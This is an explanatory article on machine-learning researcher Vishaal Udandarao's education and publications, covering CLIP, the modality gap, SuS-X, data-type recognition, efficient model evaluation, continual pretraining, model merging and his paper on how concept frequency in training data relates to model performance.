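# Vishaal Udandarao: education, research career and main publications

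## Computer science in Delhi and a master's at Cambridge, 2016–2022

Vishaal Udandarao is a machine-learning researcher who studies how training data shapes multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as images and text. His best-known work is a 2024 paper on the link between how often a concept appears in training data and how well models handle it. He began a joint PhD at Tübingen and Cambridge in 2022. On his homepage in spring 2026, he described himself as a final-year student most interested in choosing better data for pretraining.

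### Pretraining, CLIP and zero-shot classification

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from broad data, mostly gathered from the web, before being adapted to a particular task. Around 2020, most image classifiers were still pretrained on hand-labelled collections such as ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images. Labelling was slow, and the finished model could sort images only into the collection's categories.

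In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on images paired with captions instead of labels. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching public web sources with 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 results for each. CLIP is a vision-language model (VLM), a multimodal model that relates images to text, and its name now also refers to the family of models that learn in the same way.

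CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space common to both networks. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are: it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. In each training step CLIP receives a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original), and the training program computes the similarity of every image with every text. It then adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. For image i, writing sᵢⱼ for its similarity to text j, the quantity to make small is

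−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The other half of the loss is a corresponding term computed for each text. Training a model by pulling true pairs together and pushing false ones apart is called contrastive learning. No term in the loss compares one image with another, and Udandarao's master's work started from this gap.

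After pretraining, CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training examples specific to the task. The user writes each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." The text network embeds the sentences, the image network embeds the picture, and CLIP predicts the category whose sentence is most similar to the picture. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points by using that sentence instead of the category name alone, and by another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 different sentences. Their best model reached 76.2%, level with ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. The CLIP model did badly on satellite photographs, on counting objects and on finding tumours in tissue samples.

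In older work, "zero-shot" meant recognising categories that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues used the term more loosely, for tests on datasets the model had not trained on. The 400 million captioned images used for training could still include thousands of pictures of a category in the test.

### Delhi and Bengaluru, 2016–2021

Udandarao studied computer science and engineering at IIIT Delhi from August 2016 to May 2020, earning a BTech. His first research there was on chatbots to help teachers with course material. According to his May 2024 CV, he spent two years on this work from August 2018, in a lab where Anubha Gupta and Tanmoy Chakraborty advised him. The work led to EDUQA, a system that answered educational questions by mapping them onto a network of concepts, which was presented at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2019. InPHYNet, a 2020 journal paper, was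 about sorting physics texts by topic.

In *Memeify*, Vyalla, Udandarao and Chakraborty (2019) presented a meme generator. They collected 1.1 million meme captions from the web in 128 classes, each corresponding to a stock picture. They put the class name in front of each caption and trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on the result, so that a class name alone would prompt a suitable caption. If a user uploaded a new picture, the system used the class of the most similar stock picture. Twenty volunteers gave the generated memes an average of 3.1 out of 5, against 3.23 for real ones and 2.98 for an earlier generator. The volunteers also mistook generated memes for originals 66.67% of the time, against 50% for the earlier generator, as calculated from its accuracy figures. With only 20 volunteers, differences of this size are suggestive at most.

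He spent the summer of 2019 as an intern at the travel company Expedia in Gurugram, building a system to rank photographs of destinations. That July he began work with Saket Anand at IIIT Delhi on disentangled representations, in which separate parts of a model's internal code for an image stand for separate properties, such as an object's colour and its position. *DisCont* (Bhagat, Udandarao and Uppal, 2020) tried to obtain such a code without labels. The method altered an image in one known respect, such as its colours, and penalised the model if parts of the code reserved for other properties also changed. Earlier theory had shown that disentangling is impossible without some built-in assumption about the model or the data, and the choice of alterations supplied one. The evidence was modest, consisting of a comparison with one earlier method and pictures in which, for example, one car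 took on another's colour but kept its own shape.

*DisCont* drew on contrastive learning a year before CLIP. COBRA, a 2020 workshop paper on learning from two kinds of data at once, which Udandarao wrote with Rajiv Ratn Shah and others, also drew on it. From March to July 2020, Shah and Rajesh Kumar advised him at the MIDAS lab of IIIT Delhi on research into privacy leaks from people's typing, swiping and gait. One paper from this period was on inferring "soft biometrics", personal traits that do not identify someone on their own, from typing patterns on several devices.

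After graduating, Udandarao worked for a little over a year as a software engineer at Myntra, an online fashion retailer in Bengaluru, on services for about 15 million customers. During that time he also did research with Sungjin Ahn's group at Rutgers University on object-centric representations, in which a model describes a scene as a set of separate objects. The project compared two ways of separating the objects, bounding boxes and "slots", which are containers that the model learns to fill with one object each. His July 2024 publication list includes no paper with Ahn.

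### Cambridge and the modality gap

In September 2021 Udandarao moved to Cambridge for a one-year MPhil in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence, on a Prince of Wales Commonwealth Scholarship from the Cambridge Trust. According to his January 2026 CV, he finished with a distinction and a mark of 77.21 out of 100. His thesis advisers were Samuel Albanie, who later co-supervised his PhD, and Ankush Gupta of DeepMind. The University of Cambridge's *2021 - 2022 Course Highlights* include the thesis among the year's dissertations.

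Its subject was the modality gap in CLIP, the distance between the separate regions that images and texts occupy in the model's common space, even though training pulls each image towards its caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had found and named the gap in *Mind the Gap*. They traced it to the random starting state of the two networks, which confines each kind of data to a narrow cone, and to contrastive training, which fails to bring the cones together.

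In *Understanding and Fixing the Modality Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2022), Udandarao confirmed the gap on ImageNet and then looked for its causes, first with points on a circle and a sphere and then with CLIP. In the CLIP experiment, he trained small extra layers on top of the frozen model at eight temperatures between 0.005 and 1. Higher temperatures narrowed the gap but made the model worse at its downstream tasks. He thought a full account of the causes needed more work.

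A more practical result of the thesis concerned distances between images. CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so it constrains the distance between two images only indirectly. Two dog photographs can both lie at the right distance from the caption "dog" and still be close together or far apart. The image-to-image distances are therefore badly calibrated, in that they don't reliably indicate how alike two pictures are.

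To test this, Udandarao ranked ImageNet's categories by how close they were to one another, using images alone, texts alone, and images against texts. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the image-only rankings had an average agreement of 0.07 with the image-against-text rankings. The comparison assumes that the image-against-text ranking is correct, because CLIP trains on it. Images did better than text in one of the thesis's examples, where the Dalmatian's five nearest neighbours by images alone were all dogs, while four of the five by text alone were leopards, jaguars, cheetahs and tigers.

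### SuS-X

The remedy for these distances became one half of SuS-X, a method that Udandarao, Albanie and Gupta (2022) presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. They wanted to improve CLIP on a new set of categories using only the categories' names, with no further training and no images from the task.

The first half of the method makes a support set, a small collection of example images for each category. It can generate these images by using the language model GPT-3 to write descriptions of a category, such as a dog, and the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn them into pictures. It can also retrieve images by ranking the 5.85 billion image-text pairs in the public dataset LAION-5B by similarity to the category's name and keeping the top matches. Either way, the name used to obtain an image also serves as its label, and nobody has to check it.

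The second half uses these images to classify a new one. An earlier method, TIP-Adapter, did so by measuring how similar the new image was to each labelled image and letting each labelled image vote for its category in proportion. That relies on the very distances the thesis had found wanting. Udandarao and colleagues therefore went by way of the text:

1. For every image, new or in the support set, compute its similarity to the text of each category and convert the results into probabilities. A photograph of a Dalmatian might come out as 70% Dalmatian, 15% Great Dane and small amounts of everything else. This list is the image's signature.
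2. Compare the signature P of the new image with the signature Q of each support image by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 when the two are the same and grows as they differ.
3. Reverse the sign, so that the most similar support images count most, rescale, and let the images vote for their categories.
4. Add these votes, with a weight, to CLIP's ordinary zero-shot scores and to TIP-Adapter's votes.

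Udandarao named this half TIP-X, after the correction fluid Tipp-Ex. The name is a slight exaggeration, because step 4 adds the new votes to the old image-to-image votes, which still use the faulty distances.

On 19 datasets, the full method raised CLIP's average accuracy by 4.6 points, from 52.27% to 56.87%. These tests used a smaller CLIP model than the one that had reached 76.2% on ImageNet. The gain varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose from 26.83% to 45.57% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with generated pictures, and from 60.31% to 61.89% on ImageNet with retrieved ones. The method also raised the average accuracy of two other vision-language models, BLIP by 5.97 points and TCL by 11.37.

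A breakdown in the paper makes it possible to see where the 4.6 points came from:

| Version | Average accuracy on 19 datasets |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 52.27% |
| CLIP with GPT-3 descriptions added to the category texts | 55.76% |
| GPT-3 descriptions and retrieved images, with TIP-Adapter's votes only | 56.72% |
| Full SuS-X, with TIP-X's votes as well | 56.87% |

Better text accounts for 3.49 points, an idea that came from an earlier method, CuPL. The retrieved images add about one point, and the calibration fix adds 0.15, or between 0.1 and 0.4 in the paper's other combinations of text and images. Udandarao and colleagues call both the images and the fix crucial, but their results support this much better for the images. TIP-X helped more when it had real labelled examples. In the thesis, it beat TIP-Adapter by an average of 0.91 points over 11 datasets, although the lead shrank to 0.07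 once both methods received extra training.

Although the method is said to need only names, the researchers set its weights by a search on each dataset's validation images, which come from the task. When they varied one of the weights on three datasets, accuracy changed by less than a point, so the search probably explains little of the gain.

SuS-X was built for CLIP, which later models of the same type have overtaken at sorting images into fixed categories. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured 84.1% on ImageNet for one of them, SigLIP 2. General multimodal models that answer in free text scored lower. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 76.4%, but it dates from 2024 and the comparison left out its successors. CLIP is still used as a part of larger systems. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization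 in Multimodal Models* (2025) gives LLaVA and Molmo as examples of open models that use its image encoder. No one has fully closed the modality gap either. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, found that existing corrections applied after training helped only partly.

One limitation in the SuS-X paper proved more fruitful for Udandarao than the method. A support set helps only if CLIP's pretraining data included related concepts. The approach fails for concepts too rare to have appeared there, no matter how many images one generates or retrieves.

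## The joint PhD at Tübingen and Cambridge, and its collaborators

Udandarao began his PhD in October 2022 through the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a research network whose doctoral students work with two supervisors at two institutions. One supervisor is Matthias Bethge, professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning at Tübingen and director of the Tübingen AI Center. The other is Samuel Albanie, who advised Udandarao's master's thesis at Cambridge and later also worked at Google DeepMind.

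His ELLIS profile lists the PhD as running from October 2022 to September 2025. It also has an unlabelled entry for January to September 2024, which is probably the planned stay at the second university. He can't have spent that whole period there, because he started an internship at Google in Zürich in June 2024.

In his papers, Udandarao thanks the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a doctoral school, for its support. His CV lists an ELLIS PhD scholarship from 2022 and a Google PhD Fellowship in Machine Intelligence for 2024 to 2026.

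### From continual learning to training data

The project registered with ELLIS was "Multi-modal Continual Learning". Continual learning means training a system on one task after another while keeping it capable at earlier ones. Most such systems handled only one kind of data, and few researchers had studied whether large multimodal models could keep adapting in this way. Udandarao's stated goal was to build efficient tools for multimodal continual learning. By spring 2026, he described his main PhD work differently, as analysing and building better pretraining datasets for multimodal models.

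His work on the two topics overlapped. His first paper as a doctoral student already linked a weakness of vision-language models to their training data. The two papers closest to the registered project came out in August and December 2024, some months after the paper on concept frequency.

He wrote most of his 2024 papers with the same few people, especially Ameya Prabhu. The two were equal first authors of the concept-frequency paper and of a paper on more efficient model testing, and Prabhu was a core contributor to both papers on continual learning. Bethge's lab lists Prabhu as a postdoc on its web page for *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*. His interests there are data-centred machine learning, continual learning with large general-purpose models, and automated theorem proving.

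Karsten Roth and Sebastian Dziadzio worked with Udandarao on continual learning, and both were also doctoral students in ELLIS and IMPRS-IS. Dziadzio was in Bethge's lab. Roth was in the Explainable Machine Learning group, where Zeynep Akata supervised him together with Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind. Adhiraj Ghosh co-authored the concept-frequency paper.

### Recognising blur, rotation and style

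*Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg et al., 2024) tests whether models can identify an image's "data-type", meaning how it looks or what someone has done to it, rather than what it shows. For example, a model that recognises a dog in a blurred photograph may still be unable to tell that the photograph is blurred. Recognising data-types would help with tasks such as removing blurred pictures from a training set or telling bad weather from a dirty camera lens. Udandarao and Max Burg, a researcher at Tübingen and Göttingen, were equal first authors and tossed a coin for the order of their names.

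They generated 50 pictures of animals from ten species and altered each in 27 ways. Some changes were geometric, such as rotating the picture to the left, and some affected the pixels, such as adding noise. Others changed the style, such as turning the picture into a cartoon, or the content, such as showing several animals instead of one. This produced 1,350 test images, and a companion set based on real photographs added 1,250. The researchers then had 39 models, with 100 million to 80 billion parameters, match each image to a description such as "A blurred image of an animal."

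They scored the models by informedness. For each data-type, this is the share of its images that the model labels correctly, minus the share of other images that the model wrongly gives the same label. Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. The best contrastive model, of the same kind as CLIP, scored 0.47 on the generated images and 0.50 on the real ones. The best model built around a large language model scored only 0.22 and 0.25, although models of this kind were newer and often far larger. The average over all models for naming the animal was 0.89. Among the data-types, the models did fairly well on cartoons and sketches and badly on rotations and noise.

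Larger models were only slightly better. From the trend within two model families, Udandarao and colleagues estimated that a score of 0.7 would require more than a trillion parameters. The estimate is rough because that is over twelve times the size of the largest model they tested. All 39 models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

The team found two likely causes of the failures. CLIP's image embeddings formed clusters by animal but mostly not by data-type, so the data-type was hard to recover from them. The training data also contained few examples of some data-types. To estimate how many, the researchers searched the captions of LAION-2B, a public dataset used to train CLIP models, for words such as "blurry". For each data-type, they checked 100 of the matching images by hand and multiplied the total number of matches by the share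 that fitted the data-type. These estimates correlated with the models' average performance at 0.56 on the generated images and 0.49 on the real ones. A moderate correlation over 27 data-types cannot prove that scarce data caused the failures. The concept-frequency paper later applied the same idea to thousands of concepts.

Showing the models a few labelled examples did not help. TIP-Adapter, the method SuS-X built on, made CLIP worse in every setting, presumably because CLIP's image similarities mostly reflect the animal. Further training worked better. The researchers trained CLIP on eight data-types with captions that named them, such as "This is a cartoon image of a dog." On the generated images, its score for those eight rose from 0.45 to 0.67, while its score for the other 19 fell from 0.46 to 0.39. When they trained only the text network, the scores were 0.78 and 0.47. CLIP had learned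 to recognise the data-types it was trained on but had gained hardly any general ability to recognise data-types.

### Testing thousands of models cheaply

Researchers often compare image classifiers on the same test set for years and gradually tune their methods to its quirks. One remedy is to keep adding test images, but then each new model takes more computation to test. In *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2024), Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues proposed a way to limit this computation. Prabhu and Udandarao were equal first authors.

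They first combined existing test sets into two large ones. Lifelong-CIFAR10 has 1.69 million images in ten categories, and Lifelong-ImageNet has 1.98 million in ImageNet's categories. (Udandarao's homepage gives a figure lower than either, "over 1.5M samples".) Their method, Sort & Search, predicts a new model's results from those of models already evaluated on the whole test set. It rests on the assumption that images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

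Suppose that four old models have classified ten images, and that a new model arrives:

1. **Sort.** Count how many old models got each image right, and rank the images from easiest to hardest.
2. **Sample.** Test the new model on evenly spaced images in the ranking, here every second one.
3. **Search.** Go through the results from easy to hard, adding 1 for each right answer and subtracting 1 for each wrong one. Put the cutoff where the running total is highest.
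4. **Extend.** Predict that the new model gets every image up to the cutoff right and every later image wrong.

| Rank of image | Old models right, out of 4 | New model's result | Running total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | not tested | | right |
| 2 | 4 | right | 1 | right |
| 3 | 4 | not tested | | right |
| 4 | 3 | wrong | 0 | right |
| 5 | 3 | not tested | | right |
| 6 | 2 | right | 1 | right |
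| 7 | 2 | not tested | | right |
| 8 | 1 | right | 2 | right |
| 9 | 1 | not tested | | wrong |
| 10 | 0 | wrong | 1 | wrong |

The total peaks at the fourth of the five tested images, so the cutoff falls after 80% of the ranking. The prediction for image 4 is wrong, because a single cutoff cannot represent a model that fails on an easy image and succeeds on harder ones. Prabhu and colleagues proved that no other cutoff makes fewer mistakes on the tested images. The same procedure works for adding new images to the test, except that it ranks the models by accuracy and tries each new image on a small selection of them.

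In the main experiment, the researchers used 6,000 models to set the ranking for Lifelong-CIFAR10 and predicted the results of another 25,250. For Lifelong-ImageNet, the numbers were 50 and 117. Testing each new model on 2,048 images instead of the full set cut the computing time from 180 days to 5 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers call this a thousandfold saving, though by number of images it is about 830-fold for Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 970-fold for Lifelong-ImageNet. Neither figure includes the one-time computation of running the ranking models on every image.

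With 100 test images per model, 15 to 17% of the predictions for individual images were wrong. How good that is depends on the model's accuracy. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, predicting "right" for every image gives an error rate of only 20%. Prabhu and colleagues judged their method image by image because a forecast can get the overall accuracy right while getting every image wrong. If a model fails on three images and succeeds on three others, for example, a forecast that reverses all six results still gives the correct average.

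Testing on more images would hardly reduce the error. The error from testing only a sample fell to almost nothing within 100 to 1,000 images, and nearly all the rest arose because the ranking did not exactly fit new models. Prabhu and colleagues therefore suggested using different rankings for different groups of models. They tested the method only on image classifiers, and the 31,250 models in the larger experiment all came from one catalogue of related network designs, which probably made a shared ranking more accurate.

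### Updating a model in small steps

The next paper, *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (Roth, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024), returned to the project registered with ELLIS. Pretrained models go out of date, and retraining them from scratch is expensive. The paper divided updates into three sizes, as software developers do. A major update retrains the model on a large amount of new data, a minor update teaches it about a subject such as medical images or species of birds, and a patch corrects single pieces of knowledge. The paper focused on minor updates. Roth and Udandarao led the project as equals.

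The researchers built a benchmark called FoMo-in-Flux from 63 datasets, with over 2.5 million images and 23,045 concepts. Two of the datasets, *Obscure Animals* and *Obscure Things*, contain generated pictures of rare subjects to imitate the long tail, the many concepts that each appear rarely in a dataset. They trained a CLIP model on 41 of the datasets over 20 updates. Its average accuracy on these measured how much it had learned, and its accuracy on the other 22 measured how much of its earlier ability it had kept. Because storage is cheap, the researchers let every method reuse all the old data. They limited computation instead, and methods that needed more memory used up more of the limit.

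Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training all of the model's weights, learned the most and forgot the most. Methods that adjust only a few of the weights forgot little but also learned little. The best compromise was to merge the model with its own earlier version after each update:

θₜ = w · θₜ₋₁ + (1 − w) · θ′ₜ

Here θₜ₋₁ stands for the weights before the update and θ′ₜ for the weights after training on the new data. The researchers tried values of w between 0.85 and 0.95, so the merged model moved only slightly towards the newly trained one. It learned somewhat less than with ordinary fine-tuning, but on the 22 other datasets it ended slightly better than it had started. Roth had worked on the same technique in a 2022 paper, which came out of a master's thesis he supervised.

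Larger models also forgot less, even with ordinary fine-tuning, although the improvement was not steady:

| Model size (parameters) | Change on the 41 new datasets | Change on the 22 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | +9.0 points | −3.2 points |
| 428 million | +9.4 points | +0.8 points |
| 986 million | +10.1 points | −1.5 points |
| 1.37 billion | +9.8 points | −0.05 points |

Much of the paper is about the choice of data. By default, each update used roughly equal shares of new data, data from earlier updates and original pretraining data. Leaving out data from earlier updates lowered scores by 14 points on the new datasets and 2.5 on the others. Pretraining data mattered much less. When the researchers cut its share to 5%, the model gained 2.2 points on the new datasets and lost only 0.3 on the others.

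The order of the concepts strongly affected the intermediate versions of the model but had little effect on the final one. Starting with the rarest concepts gave final scores of 55.2% on the new datasets and 65.6% on the others, compared with 53.8% and 64.3% when training went from easy concepts to hard ones. The exception was going from common concepts to rare ones, after which the model had forgotten many of the common ones.

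Udandarao's master's thesis had shown that a higher temperature in CLIP's loss made the model worse. The same happened in the new experiments, where starting the updates at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.01 reduced performance on the 22 other datasets by 20%.

Roth and colleagues note that their results depend on the datasets they chose. They took most of each method's settings from earlier papers and tuned only the learning rate, so some of the weaker methods might do better with more careful tuning.

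### Merging models over time

Merging had worked well enough for the group to study it separately. In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) looked at merging "expert" models, each fine-tuned from a common base model for a different task. Most earlier work assumed that all the experts were available at once, but in practice new tasks keep arriving, and a developer needs a usable model after each one. Udandarao, Roth and Dziadzio were equal first authors, listed in random order, and the paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025.

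The researchers' TIME framework separates three choices a developer has to make: which weights each new expert starts from, which weights to release after each task, and which formula to use for combining models. Each new expert can start from the base model, the latest expert or a running average of all experts so far. The released model can be the latest expert, the running average or a fresh merge of every expert.

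They compared the options on FoMo-in-Flux, using a score that combines learning and retention. The standard approach, which trains every expert from the base model and merges them all, scored 54.6% at best. Letting each expert also train on data from earlier tasks raised the score to 58.2%, and giving recent experts more weight raised it to 58.9%. Fine-tuning with old data mixed in, without any merging, scored slightly higher at 59.1%.

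The running average worked best when the researchers used it for both the starting point and the released model. Each expert then builds on what the previous ones learned, and its own weights go back into the average. With the running average, the formula for combining models made little difference, so a developer can use a simple weighted average. Some formulas discard small changes to the weights or settle conflicts by a vote on their direction, but the models learned about equally well with all seven formulas the team tried. They differed somewhat more in how much they retained.

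The running average also kept improving over sequences of 50 and 100 tasks, while several alternatives that were competitive at first dropped sharply near the end. Udandarao and colleagues write that at larger scale, merging can outperform a model trained on all the tasks at once. Their results support this for retention in the larger models. On the combined score, the merged model came close to the jointly trained one with extra computation but did not surpass it. The experiments covered only CLIP models and a single benchmark. The best weighting of old and new models changed with the computing budget, so developers would have to tune it for their own case.

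## The 2024 paper on how often a concept appears in training data

Udandarao's earlier study of blur, rotation and style linked 27 data-types to their frequency in training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, extended this work to thousands of concepts and 34 models. The paper came out as a preprint in April and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December.

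Udandarao and colleagues doubted that models such as CLIP should be called "zero-shot". In the slides for their conference talk, they argue that the term used to refer to categories absent from training, but that this meaning faded as training sets grew so large that nobody knew what was in them. They set out to examine what these training sets contained.

### Counting 4,029 concepts

The team first chose 4,029 concepts to count, taking them from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, eight for image generation and two for retrieval, which means finding the picture that fits a caption or the reverse. In the classification sets, each category name was a concept, including actions such as brushing teeth. In the other sets, the concepts were the nouns in captions and prompts, so "A man is wearing a hat" gave "man" and "hat". They dropped any concept with fewer than five test examples.

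They then searched five pretraining datasets, the largest of which, LAION-400M, has about 400 million image-text pairs. For the captions, they built an index from each word to every caption containing it, and counted a concept of several words as present if a caption contained all of them. For the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags a picture with the items it recognises from a given list, and gave it a short description of each concept written by GPT-4. RAM++ gives each tag a probability, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.7 because they preferred missing some pictures to counting wrong ones. Tagging LAION-400M alone took 2,070 hours on one machine.

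A concept's frequency is the number of pairs in which the searches found it in both the image and the caption. The researchers searched the images as well as the captions because captions often fail to describe their pictures. In 5 to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and the caption had no concept in common. The highest figure was for YFCC-15M, whose images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people often write about the occasion instead of what the photograph shows. The researchers also judged 200 pairs by hand from each of four datasets and got similar figures, from 7 to 40.5%.

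Matching pairs seem to matter for learning too. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues found in *Misalignment Between Vision-Language Representations in Vision-Language Models* that a model can misclassify a zebra if zebras were missing from the data used to align its image and text parts, even when each part has learned the concept separately.

### The log-linear trend

Udandarao and colleagues compared the frequencies with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. They grouped the concepts by frequency and averaged the scores within each group. The result was a log-linear trend, in which each multiplication of the frequency by a fixed factor adds about the same amount of performance:

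accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

Here a is the accuracy for a concept that appears once, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 20% and b is 10 points. Accuracy is then 40% for a concept that appears in 100 pairs, 50% for 1,000 pairs and 60% for 10,000. Going from 40% to 50% takes 900 more pairs, and the next 10 points take 9,000 more. The title refers to this growth as "exponential data". The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

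The paper's real averages for classification follow the trend only roughly. These are the results for four of the ten CLIP models:

| Training data and model size | None found | 1–10 pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, 150 million parameters | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M, 150 million | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, 150 million | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
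| LAION-400M, 428 million | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Among the concepts that the search found, accuracy rises with frequency in every row, but the gain from a tenfold increase ranges from about 4 to 14 points. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy also dips for some of the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the cause is ambiguous words such as "watch" and "bear", and broad ones such as "dog", which cover very different pictures.

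The trend held for retrieval as well as classification, for three ways of wording the category names, and for frequencies counted in captions alone or images alone. It also held for SLIP and CyCLIP, two variants of CLIP with altered training objectives.

The evidence on image generators is weaker. The main measure was an automatic score for how attractive a picture looks, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject could still score well. A second automatic score, for how well the picture fits the prompt, showed a similar trend, but existing human ratings were inconsistent. The researchers therefore ran their own small study, in which six volunteers compared Stable Diffusion portraits of 360 public figures with reference photographs. The likenesses were better for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions, again in a log-linear pattern.

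Two further experiments dealt with rival explanations. One tested whether common concepts might score well simply because the training data contain near copies of the test pictures. The researchers started from a version of LAION with 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to test images, and tested a CLIP model trained on the rest. Performance dropped substantially, but the trend remained. The researchers chose which pairs to remove by their similarity to ImageNet's pictures, so near copies from the other test sets may have remained in the training data.

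The other possibility was that the trend came from some peculiarity of web data, so the researchers repeated the analysis with SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million artificial images and captions whose makers had chosen a different mix of concepts. They found the same trend there.

### "Let It Wag!"

All the web datasets had a long tail of rare concepts, and more than two-thirds of the concepts in the classification tests were almost absent relative to the size of the data. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each dataset, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although the datasets' makers had collected and filtered them in very different ways. Collecting more web data would therefore mostly add examples of concepts that are already common.

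Udandarao and colleagues used this finding to build a test of rare concepts, "Let It Wag!". They chose 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of them appear in fewer than 100 image-text pairs. The team downloaded pictures from Flickr and two search engines, kept only those dated after January 2023 to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. The test has 130,000 images, spread evenly over the concepts.

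All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. The paper puts the drop at up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps from 11.5 to 36.8 points, with 26 of the 40 models losing more than 20. Larger models lost less. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap was 24.8 points for one with 151 million parameters and 16.6 for one with 2.5 billion. A model with 986 million parameters and carefully filtered training data had the smallest gap, scoring 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on "Let It Wag!".

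Image generators also did worse on rare concepts. The researchers used three generators to make images of the 25 rarest concepts and 25 of the most common, then searched a collection of real photographs for the closest match to each image. The matching photograph showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts than for the common ones.

Rarity may not explain the whole drop. Many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft types, which are hard to tell apart however many examples a model is trained on. ImageNet has more categories, but many of them, such as everyday objects, look nothing alike.

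### Does frequency determine performance?

In the paper's subtitle, concept frequency "determines" performance. An earlier workshop version by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues was called *Pre-training Concept Frequency is predictive of CLIP Zero-shot Performance*. The results support "is predictive of" better than "determines".

One reason is that scores are averaged across concepts with similar frequencies. The scores of 100 such concepts can vary widely even when their average falls on the line. A strong correlation between the averages is therefore weak evidence that frequency accurately predicts a single concept's score.

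A bigger problem is that accuracy on equally rare concepts varies widely between datasets. In the table above, the three models of 150 million parameters score 12.0%, 25.6% and 52.1% on concepts found in 1 to 10 pairs, depending on the dataset. That 40-point spread is larger than the gain from a thousandfold increase in frequency within any one row. A model trained on more data overall probably learns about a rare bird partly from other birds. The larger LAION-400M model also beats the smaller one by 5 to 9 points at every frequency.

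The LAION-400M models score about 50 to 60% on concepts that the search did not find, roughly as well as on those found 1 to 10 times. Some of these concepts were surely present, because the strict threshold misses pictures, so Udandarao and colleagues left all the unfound concepts out of their main analysis. The trend held when they included them. The scores could reflect missed examples or generalisation to unseen concepts, and the paper's method cannot separate the two.

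The researchers concluded that a model needs exponentially more data to get better at a given concept, but they compared different concepts within a finished model. They did not add examples of a concept and train again. Common and rare concepts also differ in other ways, such as how specialised they are and how distinctive they look, and these differences may explain part of the result.

Later work came closer to such an experiment. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, changed how often CLIP trained on rare material while keeping the source data and the total number of training examples the same. They grouped similar images into clusters and set each cluster's share of the training examples in proportion to

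(cluster size)^α

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, and α = 0 gives every cluster an equal share. The researchers chose α = 0.2, so a cluster 1,000 times larger than another supplies only about four times as many examples. Images from small clusters appear repeatedly.

| Training data | Sampling | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Random | 59.8% | 31.9% |
| LAION-400M | Rebalanced | 65.0% | 42.1% |
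| DataComp-DFN | Random | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| DataComp-DFN | Rebalanced | 69.2% | 46.5% |

A little of the gain came from drawing a new sample for each pass through the data, which the random baseline did not do. When both methods did so, rebalancing still added 10.3 points on "Let It Wag!" with DataComp-DFN. This is good evidence that frequency has a causal effect on performance. It also suggests that the need for "exponential data" is less strict, since accuracy on rare concepts rose without any new images. Udandarao pursued a similar idea in his later work on Concept-Aware Batch Sampling.

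Other results also suggest that models are not limited to what appeared often in their training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* treated each concept in isolation and left new combinations of concepts as an open question. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, including Prabhu and Matthias Bethge, studied that question in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). They reused the counting method to find test images whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP retrieved these images from captions about as well as it retrieved images of familiar combinations.

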